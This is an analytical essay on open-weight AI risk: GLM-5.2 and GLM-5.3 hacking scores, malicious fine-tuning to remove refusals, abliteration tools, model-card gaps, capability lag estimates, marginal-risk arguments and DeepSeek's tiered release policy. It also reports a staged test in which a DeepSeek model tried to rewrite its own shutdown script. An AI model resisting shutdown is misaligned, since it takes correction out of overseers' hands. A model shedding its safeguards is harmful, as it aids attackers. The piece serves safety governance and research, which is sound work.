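Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Several organisations have tested it as released. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it hacking tasks but made no special effort to improve its performance. AISI says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that its results probably underestimate the open models slightly.

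The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. If GLM-5.2 already complies with everything, a test of anti-refusal training like the one Thinking Machines ran would reveal little more on those tasks. To learn more, testers would have to train GLM-5.2 in the dangerous subjects.

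Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, says in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for such a delay. But Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), reports only benchmark scores. It contains no results from safety tests, with or without fine-tuning.

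The table lists what testers have published about six open-weight models.

| Starting model | Released | Did the testers fine-tune it? | Scores on dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Yes, to remove refusals and to improve biology and hacking | Published |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small | July 2026 | Yes, to remove refusals | Not published |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Not in AISI's tests | Hacking scores from AISI and CAISI |
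| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Z.ai's model card reports no such test | Hacking scores from Z.ai |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | Not in AISI's tests | Hacking scores from AISI |

The developers of DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Mistral Large 4 may have run their own fine-tuning tests. Anyone who wants to rely on a ceiling for one of these models should check that the developer's technical report gives one, because a good reputation or a long list of benchmarks doesn't show that it exists.

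Model cards are often little help with this. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. A keyword search found mentions of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in the documentation of 256 models, but a mention doesn't show that the developer tested for those risks. Safety sections often contained only general warnings, with no information on how the developer had tested the model or which attacks defeated its safeguards. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how well its developer had documented it.

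Many models are also released without full documentation of the other models used to develop them. Applying a ceiling to a fine-tune requires knowing its starting model, which an anonymous uploader may not disclose. Casper and colleagues describe statistical methods that can reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights, or test whether two models were trained independently. These methods could at least identify an unlabelled fine-tune of gpt-oss, so that OpenAI's results could be applied to it.

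### What two months of training added to GLM

Malicious fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking, but the GLM models are a reason not to expect the same of other models. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement comes from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on enormous amounts of text. The two models were announced about two months apart.

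Z.ai reports these scores on three hacking benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench, exploiting them | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |

The improvement was modest in finding flaws but much larger in turning them into working attacks. The number of ExploitGym tasks solved more than tripled, although the best closed model in the same comparison solved 293.

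These are Z.ai's own figures, and it ran GLM-5.3 only once per task on ExploitGym. The six-hour time limit there also favours models that generate text faster. Z.ai doesn't say how much the extra training cost, and the amount may have exceeded the budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker. GLM-5.3 shares a base model with GLM-5.2, but Z.ai may not have made it by fine-tuning the downloadable GLM-5.2 weights.

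Even so, the result shows that a model's score on release can be far below what its developer can soon get from the same base. GLM-5.2's developer more than tripled its ExploitGym score this way. Whatever kept gpt-oss's gains small may not apply to the next model.

Z.ai describes GLM-5.3's hacking ability as emergent and says it developed faster than expected as post-training grew, but Axios reports that the company trained the model specifically for cyber tasks. Both may be true. If general training in programming produced much of the gain, heavily retraining an open-weight model for ordinary software work could unintentionally improve its hacking ability.

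### How far behind the closed models?

Closed models give some idea of what open-weight models will be able to do a few months later. AISI compared open-weight and closed models on 70 hacking tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also open-weight, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

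AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks like the ones OpenAI used. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model even in its day.

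Based on both kinds of test, AISI puts the lag at four to seven months. Its internal tests of models from most of 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. The cyber ranges are weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them, and AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long task. The cyber ranges also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

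Other estimates of the lag are similar. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has estimated the lag in general ability at about four months, while older estimates cited by Casper and colleagues were six to twelve months. The Next Web reports that SaferAI's tests placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in both hacking and biology. AISI warns that its figures apply only to hacking, so there is much less evidence for the biology lag.

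Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a range, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 71 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Repeated attempts don't help much if the model always stalls at the same step, but on shorter tasks they could make up for some of the difference in skill.

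### A rough date for High capability

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Adding AISI's lag gives a rough date for an open-weight model that can match it:

date of the match = release of the closed model + lag

Four to seven months after February 2026 is June to September 2026. GLM-5.2, which appeared in June, at the early end of this range, did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short tasks. On the long network attacks, it was still at the level of a closed model from November 2025. GLM-5.3 followed in August and is much better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting flaws, but AISI's comparison predates it.

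The same calculation gives dates for later closed models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports from OpenAI's documentation that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was the first model the company released externally to reach High in AI self-improvement.

| Level in OpenAI's framework | Closed model | After four months | After seven months |
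|---|---|---|---|
| High, cybersecurity | February 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Critical, cybersecurity | September 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
| High, AI self-improvement | November 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 |

Only the first row has a direct check. The second assumes that open models will keep up with the recent jumps in closed models, and AISI warns that its results don't predict this. The third is little more than a guess, because it applies a lag measured on hacking to a different skill.

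Even the first row rests on several assumptions. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High partly as a precaution, so a model that matches it hasn't necessarily reached the threshold. A model that does equally well on AISI's tasks also may not be as good at everything in OpenAI's definition, such as attacking well-defended targets without help. The dates depend on companies continuing to publish their best weights. If they stop, the open models could fall further behind even though the companies' own models don't.

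The dates might be too late, because AISI measured open models as released, and malicious fine-tuning might bring one of them up to a closed model's level earlier. For example, GLM-5.2 came out two months before GLM-5.3 and has the same base model.

### The argument from marginal risk

Developers often answer these worries by arguing that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people can already do. Thinking Machines used this reasoning for Inkling, pointing out that people could already download comparable or stronger models in the dangerous subjects.

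The argument seems even stronger for a misaligned fine-tune. By May 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,000 uncensored, or "abliterated", models, and a free tool called Heretic automates abliteration. A criminal who wants help with hacking can download one of these models, and it will do what he asks. A misaligned version of the same starting model is about as skilled but less likely to do what he wants.

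Let s_old be the skill of the best model a criminal can already get, s_new the skill of the new one, and h(s) the harm he could do with a model of skill s. The new model then adds

h(max(s_old, s_new)) − h(s_old)

The marginal risk is zero if s_new is no higher than s_old. By this measure, a misaligned gpt-oss adds nothing to misuse when anyone can download GLM-5.3, provided GLM-5.3 is better at the task. The marginal risk of gpt-oss has probably fallen since its release because better models have appeared.

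The calculation requires s_old, but Wallace and colleagues maliciously fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so their study doesn't show how dangerous the models they compared it with already were. If one of those models could have reached High after the same training, gpt-oss would have added little to the existing danger.

The opposite mistake is more worrying. A developer who compares models only as released could approve a new one that looks weaker than the existing models but becomes more dangerous than them after malicious fine-tuning. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 45 on some dangerous task and malicious fine-tuning can raise its score to 50. A new model that scores 43 appears to add nothing, but if fine-tuning can raise its score to 58, releasing it increases the worst-case score by eight points.

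### Many small steps

A low marginal risk is also compatible with a high total. Suppose every developer releases a model only if it is at most δ points more dangerous than the best one already available. If the best model scores R₀ at the start, then after n releases the level can be as high as

R₀ + nδ

If each release adds three points to a starting score of 45, the fifth reaches the danger level of 60. Each of the five developers could truthfully say that its own model added only a little. Several companies release models every few months, so this may not take long.

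A developer can avoid this by combining the comparison with a fixed limit, as DeepSeek now plans to do. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a policy that DeepSeek published on December 3, 2026 sorts models into three tiers for each of hacking, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control includes self-replication and self-improvement, so the policy covers several dangers that OpenAI's fine-tuning test left out.

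- L1 models are weaker in that area than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can release their weights under its ordinary procedures.
- L2 models match or beat the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must compare them with fixed red lines, reduce the risks it finds and get approval from its ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the leading closed models. DeepSeek will release their weights only if it can document a safety margin below the red lines.

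The red lines should stop a long series of small steps, because they don't move when a competitor releases a stronger model. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders may find the result as hard to check as METR found OpenAI's threshold for High.

Another weakness of the first tier is that it compares models as they are. DeepSeek says it will test every model without the safety filters on its own servers, because those filters don't accompany downloaded weights. That's sensible, but it still tests the model with its original weights. Neither ChinaTechNews nor Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a Chinese report on the policy, mentions any adversarial fine-tuning. Without it, DeepSeek could put the hypothetical model that scores 43 in the lowest tier without discovering that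 training can raise its score to 58.

### Misalignment as an added danger

The comparison with uncensored models assumes that the user intends harm, not that someone has installed a corrupted model in good faith. Measuring the marginal risk of a corrupted coding assistant would require comparing it with the corrupted models and software packages already in circulation. Semgrep knew of no public case of poisoning in a widely used open model, so the first successful one could add substantial risk even if the model's capabilities were ordinary.

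Liu reports that DeepSeek similarly distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that is also inclined to, and holds that risk depends on a model's tendencies, resources and surroundings as well as its capabilities. A misaligned fine-tune can give a model that is able to deceive the inclination to do so without changing its capability ranking.

An ordinary open-weight model isn't always well behaved either. ChinaTechNews reports that in Concordia AI's tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 40% of cases without DeepSeek's filters and 12% with them. These were staged tests, and the article doesn't give the number of trials. But people who run downloaded weights don't have those filters, so the higher figure is the relevant one for them. Deliberate misalignment may therefore add less to this behaviour than the version on DeepSeek's website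 would suggest.

### gpt-oss or a stronger model?

Suppose two research groups apply the same misalignment training, one to gpt-oss-120b and the other to GLM-5.3, and the training barely changes either model's skill. That was the usual result in the studies of emergent misalignment.

The first group can use OpenAI's results to estimate how good their model could be at hacking. It should be no better than OpenAI's malicious fine-tune, plus an allowance for what OpenAI missed and for what stronger teacher models have made possible since. In 2025 that fine-tune couldn't complete any of OpenAI's simulated attacks without hints. The allowance may be large, but the group has a measured result to start from and a description of how OpenAI got it.

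The second group has only the scores of GLM-5.3 as released, which are a minimum for what someone could get out of the weights. A misaligned version that kept the released model's skill could write working exploits for about 15% of the tasks in ExploitGym, according to Z.ai's figures. The group has no published estimate of how far more training could raise that rate. If their model leaked, anyone could train it further.

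Size offers some protection, because far fewer people have the hardware to retrain a very large model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so at two bytes each its weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, compared with 61 gigabytes for gpt-oss-120b. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month but listed only three fine-tunes. But it also listed 37 compressed versions, which need less memory, and an attacker with the budget OpenAI assumed could rent enough chips anyway.

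For research on misalignment, gpt-oss is the safer of the two starting models, and it should be good enough for many experiments. But fine-tuning on insecure code did not misalign it in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, and a method that detects deception in a weak model may fail on a strong one. A group that needs GLM-5.3 for those reasons could first maliciously fine-tune a copy on isolated machines, then use the result to decide how securely to store the misaligned version and whether to publish it.
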